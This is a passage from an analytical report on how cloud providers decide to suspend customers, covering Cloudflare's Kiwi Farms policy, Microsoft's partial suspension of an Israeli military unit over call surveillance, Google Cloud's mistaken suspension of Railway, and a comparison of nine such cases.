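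There is strong evidence that withdrawing services was not enough. The forum later returned, at least for a time, to its earlier level of activity. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) pointed out that when a failure at Cloudflare disrupted X and ChatGPT for hours on 18 November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed online because it no longer depended on the company. The evidence that arrests would have worked is weaker. The study does not compare forums where arrests were made with forums where they were not, and its own examples are mixed. Smaller drug markets replaced Silk Road after the FBI closed it and its founder went to prison, and several successors replaced Raid Forums, whose administrator was also arrested.

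### Cloudflare's policy and figures since

Cloudflare still separates hosting from security. It says on its current abuse page that infrastructure services, especially those that protect against attacks, should generally be neutral about content. It still forwards complaints about the sites it protects, but people making some kinds of complaint can ask it not to inform the site's operator, which matters to anyone reporting a forum like Kiwi Farms. The page mentions "instances in which action lower down the stack is appropriate" but doesn't list them, and it has no rule for emergencies.

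Cloudflare publishes abuse figures twice a year. Its *Transparency Report H2 2025*, the latest available in mid-October 2026, lists no voluntary terminations in 2025. In the second half of that year, it cut off 1,337 domains over child abuse material and five under a US court order. It also restricted access to 2,791 domains in particular countries because of official orders there, many of them about copyright.

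For content that Cloudflare hosts, the report gives the number of complaints as well as actions. In the same six months, Cloudflare or its customers acted on 67,941 of 121,681 copyright complaints, but on only 7 of 176 complaints about threats. The low rate for threats doesn't prove neglect, because the report doesn't separate invalid complaints from ones that Cloudflare considered and rejected. Where Cloudflare didn't automate its response, the median complaint about hosted content took 154 hours, or more than six days, including the time customers had to respond.

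ADL mainly criticises these reports for what they leave out. Most of the complaints Cloudflare receives are about sites that it protects but does not host, as was the case with Kiwi Farms. Cloudflare publishes no count of such complaints from private individuals and organisations, except those about technical abuse such as phishing. If Sorrenti complained about Kiwi Farms today, her complaint would not appear among the 176. If Cloudflare blocked another such forum, the next report would show one voluntary termination, but not how many similar requests Cloudflare had turned down.

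## Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense, 2025

In August 2018 someone complained to Microsoft about two posts on Gab, a lightly moderated social network that ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The posts, by the white supremacist Patrick Little, called for the "complete eradication" of all Jews. Microsoft concluded that they incited violence and broke its acceptable use policy. It told Gab that it risked suspension unless it removed the posts or responded within 48 hours, according to a statement reproduced in BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why Microsoft Threatened To Ban Gab Over Hate Speech*. BloombergQuint's *Microsoft Threatens to Pull Gab Services Over Anti-Semitic Posts* reported that Gab could have longer if it preferred to move to another host. Gab avoided suspension, but accounts differ on who deleted the posts. GeekWire (2018) reported that Little deleted them himself that day, while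 Gab's founder, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft could suspend cloud hosting for Gab* (2018), said that Little failed to delete them and Gab did it for him.

Those two posts were public, and deleting them ended the breach. In 2025 Microsoft had to judge what the Israel Ministry of Defense stored and processed in private, without looking at that material, because its own privacy rules didn't allow it.

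### From "no evidence" to a partial suspension

In May 2025, after employees and the press asked whether the Israeli military used Azure and Microsoft's AI services to harm people in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had carried out an internal review and hired an unnamed outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on a separate government cloud that other companies supplied.

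On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. It was based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure it could store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and its staff spoke of "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the archive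 had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

Microsoft told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The Israeli military replied that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication it sent a second statement denying that Microsoft had ever worked with it "on the storage or processing of data". This was hard to believe even then, because Microsoft had acknowledged in May that it sold the ministry cloud services, which consist mostly of storage and processing.

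Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. It said its standard terms prohibited the kind of use the Guardian had described.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain services to a unit within the ministry. The review was still under way, but Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. He did not name the unit or say who had made the decision. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports, citing the Guardian's sources, that Microsoft had told Israeli officials late the previous week that Unit 8200 had violated its terms.

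The ministry received a fuller review than Parler or Kiwi Farms. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's article and Smith's announcement, and a law firm examined the facts, although Microsoft had chosen and hired the firm. Microsoft wrote in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it also gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary does not describe their response.

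### Investigating without opening the files

The investigators read Microsoft's own records about the ministry, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington read any of the ministry's content. Smith explained that Microsoft does not open customers' files in this type of investigation, out of respect for their privacy.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
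|---|---|---|
| **Financial records** | Which services the customer bought, how much it used and in which country | What the stored files contain |
| **Internal documents** | What the customer told Microsoft it planned to do | Whether it carried out the plan |
| **Emails and messages** | What Microsoft's staff knew or suspected | Anything they never learned or never wrote down |

AWS could learn about as much from its bills to Tidewater, which would show how much storage the forum used and how much text AWS translated for it. If both figures tripled in a month, AWS would know that the forum was busier, but not whether its members were planning a crime.

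Smith named two pieces of evidence, the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Both are consistent with the Guardian's account, but they would also be consistent with a large archive of drone footage. The emails and internal documents were therefore probably more important, though Microsoft has not quoted any of them.

The best-known figure in the case, 200 million hours of audio, is also uncertain. According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, which the Guardian converted to about 200 million hours. That allows about 58 megabytes per hour, but standard telephone audio needs half that or less, so the same space could hold far more calls. The servers could also have held far fewer calls, because dozens of military units rented services from Microsoft and the reporters could not tell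 how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Investigators also cannot easily distinguish mass surveillance from ordinary police work using records of this kind. A suspect's call recorded with a judge's permission takes up as much space and costs as much to transcribe as anyone else's. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to look at the files, get an honest description from the customer, or find a member of staff who knew.

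This makes Microsoft's statement in May much less reassuring than it sounded. Reviewers who can't see a customer's content may well find no evidence of misuse even if the customer is misusing the service. Smith thanked the Guardian and said that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information that Microsoft could not access. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice organisation, objected that journalists, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, had identified the misuse.

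Smith's privacy explanation accounts for only part of the failure, because the leaked documents were Microsoft's own. They recorded daily contact between its engineers and the unit, and the unit's plan to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. An intelligence source told the reporters that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The first reviewers could have found at least some of this without opening customer files. They may have asked the wrong people, or asked whether Azure had been used to help kill anyone when they should have asked what the unit stored there.

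Some evidence suggests that the reviewers got incomplete answers. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, announced his departure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Microsoft's headquarters had been investigating a claim that the Israeli office was not fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft has not confirmed the claim. If it is true, the reviewers relied partly on records and interviews from an office that had reasons to keep the customer happy. In 2023 Microsoft had estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

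AWS had an easier case in July 2021, when it shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the phone spyware Pegasus to governments. Amnesty International's technical staff had examined phones infected with Pegasus and found that they had been in contact with servers behind Amazon's content delivery network. AWS closed the accounts within about a day of Amnesty publishing its findings, Motherboard reported. Like Microsoft, AWS acted on outsiders' findings, and the year before, it had not answered Motherboard's questions about similar evidence. But Pegasus left traces on the phones it infected, so Amnesty could publish technical details for AWS and other researchers to check, whereas people whose calls are stored in a private archive have no such traces to examine. Breaking into phones also plainly violated AWS's ban on attacking other people's devices, while Microsoft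 had to find a rule that prohibited storing phone calls.

### The clause behind the claim

Microsoft has said repeatedly that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but neither Smith's message nor the final summary quotes a clause. The summary refers to the acceptable use policy and a separate code of conduct for AI services.

The AUP doesn't mention surveillance. The version in Microsoft's *For Online Services* from February 2025, six months before the Guardian's article, has eight prohibitions. The closest are the general bans on unlawful use and on violating "the rights of others". To rely on the first, Microsoft would have to name a law that the unit broke, and the Israeli military maintains that it complies with international law. The second fits better if those rights include privacy, which Smith called a fundamental right, but the phrase is as vague here as in AWS's policy.

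The code of conduct is much more specific. The April 2025 version bars customers from using Microsoft's AI services for "unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking, or harassment of a person". It also bans "ongoing surveillance" or persistent tracking of an individual through any of their personal data without their valid consent. A system that transcribes and translates the calls of people who don't know they are being recorded clearly falls under this wording.

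The surveillance clause is worded too broadly. It doesn't distinguish mass surveillance from the surveillance of one suspect, and it has no exception for governments. Another item in the same code, on inferring people's sensitive attributes, does make an exception for lawful use by police and government bodies under the supervision of independent courts. Read literally, the surveillance clause forbids police with a warrant from running a kidnapper's calls through Microsoft's transcription service, because the kidnapper hasn't consented. Microsoft probably doesn't enforce it that way. In practice, the line between permitted and forbidden surveillance is the one in Smith's message, which refers to mass surveillance of civilians, although the clause doesn't mention "mass" surveillance or "civilians".

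The code also applies only to AI services. Microsoft therefore had a good basis in its terms for disabling the unit's AI services, and a weaker one for disabling its storage. It could argue that the unit stored the recordings to process them with AI, so both were part of one prohibited use. That argument seems fair, but it would not cover a customer who stored recordings on Azure and transcribed them somewhere else.

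Microsoft's description of these two documents changed during the case. In May 2025 it said they prohibited uses that inflict harm on people or affect them in ways the law forbids. In the final summary it said they prohibit uses that "facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations". Smith wrote that Microsoft had insisted on this principle for more than two decades. That may well be true of the company's policy, but customers would have had trouble finding the principle in the contract.

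### What the ministry lost and what it kept

Microsoft disabled only specific subscriptions, the separate accounts through which an Azure customer rents services. This is consistent with its promise in the AUP to suspend only as far as reasonably necessary. In the final summary, Microsoft confirmed that it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. Smith had said in September that the company would also continue its work to protect Israel from cyberattacks.

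By then the unit had apparently taken much of its data elsewhere. According to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions, so nobody has confirmed where the data went. A slow investigation is fairer to a customer than an overnight block, but it also gives the customer time to leave if the press reports it.

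The ministry could also turn to other suppliers. Amazon and Google hold the contracts for Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud programme, and agreed to build data centres in Israel partly to keep sensitive data out of reach of foreign regulators, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) explains. Some defence systems had moved from Microsoft to those two companies by May 2026, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*. The ministry was still expected to seek renewal of its main Microsoft contracts later in the year, probably on a smaller scale.

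In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to check their supply chains for human rights abuses might lead to orders restricting Israel's access to foreign cloud services. It noted that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft restricted the services in 2025 under its own terms, with no court involved.

The military publicly played down the loss. Scoop's *Violating The Terms Of Service* quotes an official who told the Times of Israel that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF" because the unit had known about the measure beforehand and backed up its data. Another official called Microsoft's decision unilateral.

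A criminal case in the United States suggests that the backups were incomplete. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023, and their evidence includes six recorded phone calls. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies. The site reported no ruling on his request, and the originals may still exist.

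If the Shin Bet's account is accurate, it is better evidence of what Azure held than anything in Microsoft's business records, because an Israeli agency would be confirming that recordings of Palestinians' phone calls were on Microsoft's cloud, which the military had denied. The account doesn't show that the archive covered everyone, since the calls were those of a man whom prosecutors accuse of a serious crime. It also leaves the scope of the suspension unclear, because Smith described services to one unit of the Ministry of Defense, and the Shin Bet is a separate agency. The Shin Bet may have relied on Unit 8200's archive, or Microsoft may have disabled more than it announced.

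Under one of Oracle's clauses, a suspended customer keeps read-only access to its files. A suspension like that would have avoided this problem, but it would also have let the customer keep reading its archive of intercepted calls, which is what Microsoft wanted to stop.

### Disabling a use or dropping the customer

Human rights groups welcomed the decision but wanted Microsoft to go further. Amnesty International (2025) urged it to investigate all its contracts with Israel that involved surveillance or AI. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter of 26 September in which six organisations asked Microsoft to re-examine every contract with the Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. They based this request on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, which Microsoft endorses and which call for closer checks on customers in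 a war zone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also wrote to Google and Amazon about their work for Israel. It reported that neither company gave a substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

Protesting employees wanted Microsoft to end its work for the Israeli military. Many belonged to No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former staff. One engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's developer conference in May 2025. In August protesters set up a camp at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and some got into Smith's office. Microsoft then fired two employees. When Haimovich left, the campaign said it would not let Microsoft "scapegoat one or a handful of individuals", according to Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech to Spy*. A year after the camp, organisers were still demanding that Microsoft cut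 its ties to the military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

The disagreement is partly about whether a provider should act against a particular use or against the customer as a whole. Microsoft's terms prohibit particular uses, so it disabled the subscriptions it found connected with a prohibited use. This spares services that nobody has complained about, such as those that protect hospitals and power stations from hackers. It also gives the customer a reason to comply, because a customer who expects to lose all its services anyway gains nothing by fixing one problem.

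However, this approach depends on telling one use from another, and the investigation showed that Microsoft can't do this well. Microsoft found a problem in certain subscriptions after reporters had described the project in detail. Nobody has published a similar description of the ministry's remaining subscriptions, and Microsoft can't read their contents. Its confidence in them is therefore based on much the same kind of evidence as its mistaken statement in May. The ministry still buys translation services from Microsoft, which either a diplomat or someone listening to intercepted calls could use.

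When a provider can't inspect how a customer uses its service, it has to decide how far to trust the customer's word, and it has reason to ask for more than that from a customer who has broken the terms before. This doesn't prove that Microsoft should have dropped the ministry, but Microsoft could have made further service conditional on a written account of what each subscription was for, or on an inspection by someone with an Israeli security clearance. It has not said whether it asked for either.

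### Changes at Microsoft through 2026

According to EFF, several organisations, including Amnesty and Access Now, asked Microsoft on 7 May 2026 to publish the findings of its investigation. Microsoft released its summary four weeks later, on 4 June, the same day the Guardian published *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The summary is only a few pages long, and Microsoft did not publish Covington's own report. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September.

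Most of the summary's new material concerns what Microsoft will do differently. It listed five steps:

- stricter checks before it signs contracts related to national security;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or a political situation changes;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
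- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The second step, on clearances, may be the most revealing, because an employee with an Israeli clearance could know what a military customer is doing and be forbidden by law to tell a manager in Redmond. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that investigators looked into whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties. Microsoft did not explain why clearances were on the list and did not mention Haimovich's departure.

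The five steps are meant to get Microsoft better information from people, by asking the customer more before the contract starts and making it easier for staff to speak up afterwards. None of them lets Microsoft see more of what a customer stores. They are a sensible response to a case in which employees probably knew more than headquarters did, but they would work less well with a customer who rents ordinary storage through a website and never talks to an engineer.

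Microsoft changed the contract very little. Its log of revisions, the *Summary of Changes*, has no entry on surveillance between September 2025 and September 2026. Microsoft updated the AUP on 15 June 2026, eleven days after it published the investigation summary, but logged the change as "for clarity". By August the list of prohibitions had grown to twelve, from eight in February 2025, but none of the additions concerned surveillance. One stated aim of the five steps was to make Microsoft's decisions more predictable for customers. A line in the AUP banning mass surveillance would have helped a lot with that and would have taken almost no effort.

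Two smaller revisions could matter in a similar case, though Microsoft linked neither to Israel. In May 2026 it added terms on automated classifiers, programs that look for violations in customers' use of its AI services. In June it specified that the code of conduct, including its surveillance clause, also applies to other companies' AI models used through Azure. A unit that transcribed intercepted calls with any model on Azure would now be breaking an explicit rule, and the classifiers might detect it. If the unit only stored the recordings there, Microsoft would again have to rely on its own billing records and emails for evidence.

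## Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway, 2026

On 19 May 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, apparently before anyone at Google had looked at it. Google reversed the decision within about 20 minutes, but Railway needed roughly eight hours to restore its service. Microsoft, by contrast, investigated the Israeli ministry for 50 days before it disabled anything.

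Railway runs its customers' code on servers. It has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), and pays Google about $2 million a month, according to The Stack (2026). In March 2025 Railway finished moving its customers' software onto its own machines, but it left its main database and its API (the interface through which programs send it instructions) on Google Cloud because it considered the risk acceptable. When demand outgrew its own machines in early 2026, it rented more machines from AWS and Google.

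### The timeline

Two Railway employees, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, published a detailed timeline of the outage:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| **22:10** | Railway's monitoring detects that the API is failing |
| **22:19** | Staff discover that Google has suspended the account |
| **22:22** | They file an emergency ticket and contact their account manager at Google |
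| **22:29** | Google restores access to the account, but the machines are still stopped and the disks out of reach |
| **22:35** | Software on AWS and on Railway's own machines starts to become unreachable |
| **23:54** | All disks are ready |
| **01:30** | Machines on Google Cloud begin to recover |
| **01:38** | Visitors' traffic flows again |
| **04:00** | The API, dashboard and logins work |
| **06:14** | Railway treats the outage as over but keeps watching |

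In the text accompanying this timeline, Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20. The timeline contradicts this, since it shows the first failures ten minutes earlier and Railway's staff finding the cause one minute earlier. The timeline is probably more reliable because its first entry came from automated monitoring. TechRadar used the 22:20 time when it reported that Google lifted the suspension nine minutes after the trouble began. If the timeline is right, Google took at least 19 minutes to lift it.

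### Restoring an account and restoring a service

Lifting a suspension restores the owner's access to a project but doesn't necessarily restart the software that the suspension stopped. For example, Google warns customers that they may have to restart services manually after a billing suspension.

Railway had to recover its disks, machines and networking separately. A database server needs both its data disk and a network connection to be useful. The disks were ready by 23:54, but Railway waited more than an hour and a half after that for Google's networking to return. When Khanduri and De Arkland published their account, they were still waiting to hear whether Google was at fault for that delay.

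The recovery caused more problems. Railway had to hold back a queue of customers' software updates so that they didn't all start at once. Its systems had also lost their temporary copies of data from GitHub, the site where many customers keep their code. Railway's systems sent so many requests to replace this data that GitHub began refusing some, which blocked logins and new builds for a while. The outage also reset Railway's records of who had accepted its terms of service, so customers had to accept them again.

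Software on AWS or Railway's own machines kept running, but visitors couldn't reach it. Their requests go first to Railway's edge proxies, servers that look up which machine runs a customer's software and pass the request on. The proxies got the list of machines from a system on Google Cloud and kept temporary copies. Once the copies expired, the proxies couldn't tell where to send requests and returned "not found" errors. According to the timeline, the errors began at 22:35, but Khanduri and De Arkland wrote elsewhere that the network kept working for an hour. Both could be true if the copies expired gradually.

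If Tidewater had hosted its forum on one of Railway's AWS machines, it would have had no contract with Google and probably wouldn't have known that it depended on Google. During the outage, its posts would have been intact and its software running, but its members would have seen an error page. Its staff couldn't have fetched a backup and moved elsewhere because, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*, customers get their backups through the dashboard and API, which were both down.

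Railway ran its databases in several Google data centres to protect against losing one, but the account suspension cut off all of them at once. It now plans to spread the databases across AWS and its own machines and keep Google only as a backup. Khanduri and De Arkland took full responsibility for the dependency on Google. That dependency explains why the outage spread beyond Google Cloud, but not why Google suspended the account.

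### Whether Google gave any warning

Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google's action affected many accounts and that there was "no proactive outreach to individual customers" beforehand. TechRadar reported, without naming a source, that Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned affected users that it might lock them out. However, the same article describes the sweep as affecting accounts without prior warning.

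Railway's staff would know whether they had seen a warning, but not what Google had sent to anyone else unless Google told them. Google may have warned the customers whose accounts it thought criminals had hijacked, without counting Railway among them. Or it may have sent Railway a warning that nobody read. Google advises customers to make sure its compliance emails don't go to spam, so some presumably do. Railway's account manager doesn't seem to have expected the suspension either. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) quotes Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, as saying that the company's contacts at Google "were confused".

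The cause of the suspension is just as unclear. InfoQ stated that it was nothing Railway did. But Khanduri and De Arkland wrote only that Google had suspended the account "incorrectly", and Saraceno's theory was that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. A company that runs strangers' code is an obvious place for a cryptocurrency miner to hide. If one of Railway's customers was mining, Google's system could have correctly flagged that customer but wrongly suspended everyone else. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

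Google had not answered The Stack's request for comment or publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ wrote about the case, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. The claim that the suspension was a mistake therefore rests on Railway's word and on how quickly Google lifted it. That is fairly good evidence, although a provider might also lift a suspension quickly to give a customer worth $2 million a month the benefit of the doubt.

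Eight years earlier, Google had promised to be more careful about suspending customers. In June 2018 it suspended, without warning, a customer's system for monitoring hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants. After the customer complained publicly, Google Cloud published *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*, Google said it would stop automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who had arranged to pay offline, and would have a second person review other accounts before suspending them. Tech Monitor reported that customers with a history of paying online would get five days' advance notice.

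Google's promise concerned suspected fraud. Railway seems to be the kind of customer it was meant for, but Google could class a mining sweep as a security emergency, and its rules allow it to suspend a project without warning in such an emergency.

### Wrongly suspending and failing to suspend

Providers have good reasons to act fast. A thief with a customer's login can rent machines in the customer's name and mine cryptocurrency on them until someone notices, and Google holds customers responsible for the charges if they secured their resources poorly. In 2023, Google offered to reimburse up to $1 million of such charges for customers enrolled in the premium tier of its security service (Weiss, 2023), a limit high enough to suggest that a slow response can be very expensive.

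Some customers who say they did nothing wrong turn out to be mistaken. Fortune (2016) reported that the company CareSet lost access to Google's cloud for a day. Its representative, Trotter, complained in a blog post, then found that CareSet's own configuration error had let outsiders misuse some of its sites. Trotter still maintained, reasonably, that Google's message had been unclear and unhelpful.

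With a given detection system, a provider can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other. If it suspends accounts on weak evidence, it stops more miners and cuts off more innocent customers. How many more depends heavily on how rare mining is. Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and miners have taken over 1,000 of them. Its system catches 95% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the legitimate ones. (All these numbers are hypothetical.)

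- The system flags 950 of the 1,000 hijacked accounts.
- It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 legitimate accounts.
- Of the 5,945 accounts it flags, 84% are legitimate.

This system classifies 99.5% of legitimate customers correctly, yet about five out of six of its suspensions are mistakes. Legitimate accounts are so much more common than hijacked ones that the 0.5% it misclassifies outnumber the hijacked accounts it catches. Google's assurance that such errors are "extremely rare" could be true as a share of all customers, but a suspended customer would learn almost nothing from it about the odds that Google has made a mistake.

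A suspension is more likely to be correct when abuse surges, as TechRadar reported it had in May. If miners took over 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000, the same system would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly flag 4,950 others, so about two-thirds of its suspensions would be right. This is a decent argument for acting on flags during a surge, but the system would still wrongly flag about as many innocent customers as before.

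Human review would help, and the provider could limit it to the largest accounts. Checking all of the original 5,945 accounts at ten minutes each would take almost 1,000 hours, and the miners would keep running up bills in the meantime. But if 200 of the million accounts are as large as Railway's, the system will wrongly flag only about one of them. Calling that customer before suspending it would take little effort and could prevent millions of other people's projects from going offline.

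A thief inside a large account can probably rent many more machines, so delaying a suspension also does more harm. A provider could limit that harm by stopping only the suspicious machines in the meantime, much as Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions. Google instead suspended Railway's whole production account.

### An account manager and an appeal form

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic suspended Belo, a fintech firm, and reversed the decision after about 15 hours as a false positive. Google reversed its suspension of Railway much sooner, but Railway spent most of its eight-hour outage repairing the effects. A faster appeal would have saved Railway only a few minutes, though it could have saved Belo most of a day. A customer of an AI model normally has no disks or network of its own at the supplier to repair, so it can usually start work again once its access returns.

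Railway got its account back seven minutes after filing a ticket and contacting its account manager. The account manager may not have been the reason, because Google's action had affected many accounts and Google may already have been reversing it. Saraceno complained to Sharwood that Google's support team took an hour to engage, which may refer to help with the disks and networking after the account was restored.

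Smaller customers have described a much slower process. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes the suspensions of SSLMate, a company that manages security certificates for websites. During the first suspension, in 2024, Google told Ayer to write from the email address attached to the account. The message bounced because Google had disabled that address. Google then asked for the IDs of SSLMate's projects, which Ayer could look up only in the console that Google had locked.

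In autumn 2025, Google suspended SSLMate on two Fridays in a row. After the second suspension, Ayer appealed, and on Sunday received an automated email saying that Google had now suspended SSLMate's access completely. On Monday, Ayer's blog post about this reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, and Google restored the account within hours. Google never explained any of the three suspensions, regardless of any legal right to an explanation that SSLMate may have had.

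Two days after Railway's outage, a developer called Tanveer116004 (2026) described a similar problem in *URGENT*. Google had suspended the developer's smart home project for activity "consistent with hijacked resources". The developer had found no unexpected charges and suspected that Google's own testing of the product had triggered the suspension. Without access to the logs, however, the developer couldn't check this or explain the cause, as Google's appeal process requires. The developer asked for 24 hours' access to the logs. A Google community manager replied with a link to an article about suspensions and appeals.

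This is only the developer's side, and the project may really have been hijacked. But a customer with an account manager could at least have asked someone to check the logs.

An account manager can reach the enforcement team without going through the locked account, and can explain that a customer's odd-looking activity is its normal business. However, the team may not treat the manager's word as strong evidence. When customers try to recover a project that has lost its owners, Google refuses to accept a representative's approval as proof of ownership, because its representatives can't see what is in the project. The main advantage for a large customer is probably getting a person's attention quickly. SSLMate and CareSet seem to have got that attention through publicity, as Google became more helpful to CareSet after noticing Trotter's post. Publicity doesn't work for everyone, though, and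 the smart home developer's plea had 11 views.

Railway's own customers also got different treatment depending on their contracts. *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*, by the customer youngsuk-kim, asked Railway for credits or a refund. The first reply came from a bot that had no information yet about the outage. It recommended a tier for customers who spend $5,000 a month, and Railway's system marked the request as solved. Employees later apologised for the bot but said Railway gives credits for downtime only to customers with enterprise contracts.

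## Where the decisions agree and where they are inconsistent

Railway and 8chan each lost everything their provider supplied, with little or no warning, although Google's automated system suspended Railway by mistake and Cloudflare's Matthew Prince dropped 8chan deliberately. The table compares these two decisions with seven others. "None reported" means no published account mentions any.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Evidence | Notice in hours | Chance to cure | Appeal | Scope | What the customer did next |
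|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WikiLeaks** (AWS, 2010) | Call from Senate staff, though Amazon denied this | Not disclosed | Published cables | Not reported; offline within a day of the call | None reported | None reported | Whole site | Returned to a Swedish host |
| **Daily Stormer** (Cloudflare, 2017) | Site's claim that Cloudflare supported it, after Charlottesville | Prince | The site's own statements | None reported | None reported | None reported | All services | Found another protector |
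| **Gab** (Microsoft, 2018) | Complaint about two posts | Not disclosed | The posts | 48 | Yes | Could reply before the deadline | Two posts | Stayed online |
| **8chan** (Cloudflare, 2019) | El Paso shooting | Prince | Manifesto and the site's record | About 3.5 | None reported | None reported | All services | Returned after three months |
| **Parler** (AWS, 2021) | Violent posts, after the Capitol attack | Not disclosed | Posts that Parler didn't defend | 24 to 48 | None after the notice | Judge refused an injunction | Whole account | Returned after five weeks |
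| **Kiwi Farms** (Cloudflare, 2022) | Threats, during a public campaign | Cloudflare; Prince announced it | Posts that Cloudflare didn't quote | None reported | None reported | None reported | Whole forum | Returned after repeated outages |
| **Israeli ministry** (Microsoft, 2025) | Press investigation | Not disclosed; Smith announced it | Company records, which a law firm reviewed | Some warning, length not disclosed | Could show that its use complied | None reported | Certain subscriptions | Apparently moved data elsewhere |
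| **SSLMate** (Google, 2025) | Never explained | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None reported | None reported | Succeeded after publicity | All access | Back after a weekend |
| **Railway** (Google, 2026) | Automated sweep | Automated system | Not disclosed | None, according to Railway | None | Account back in about 20 minutes | Whole production account | Back after about eight hours |

No one outside the company had to approve any of these decisions before they took effect. Only Parler got a hearing before a judge, and it had been offline for a week and a half by the time she ruled. The decisions were also fairly uniform in scope, with seven of the nine customers losing their whole site or account. The two exceptions were both Microsoft customers.

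The decisions varied more in how much notice customers got, which affects more than fairness because a customer can use the time to move. In January 2015 a registrar cancelled 8chan's domain over child abuse images but let the owner redirect visitors to a new address. According to Squire, the site regained its old popularity ranking in less than a month. In August 2019 it lost its domain and its protection from attacks almost without warning, and its successor, 8kun, never ranked as high again. The comparison is imperfect because a mass shooting preceded the second loss and the rankings only approximate traffic. But it suggests that a company has a reason to give no notice when it wants to weaken a site, even though giving none also does the most damage if the company has cut off the wrong customer.

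### Layer and severity

If the layer of service explained the differences, hosts would act fairly readily and companies lower in the stack hardly ever would. Some of the decisions in the table fit this pattern. Microsoft, as a host, acted over two posts, while Cloudflare, which mostly protects sites hosted elsewhere, waited for extreme events. The layer also helps explain why Cloudflare cut off whole sites, since it can't delete a forum post.

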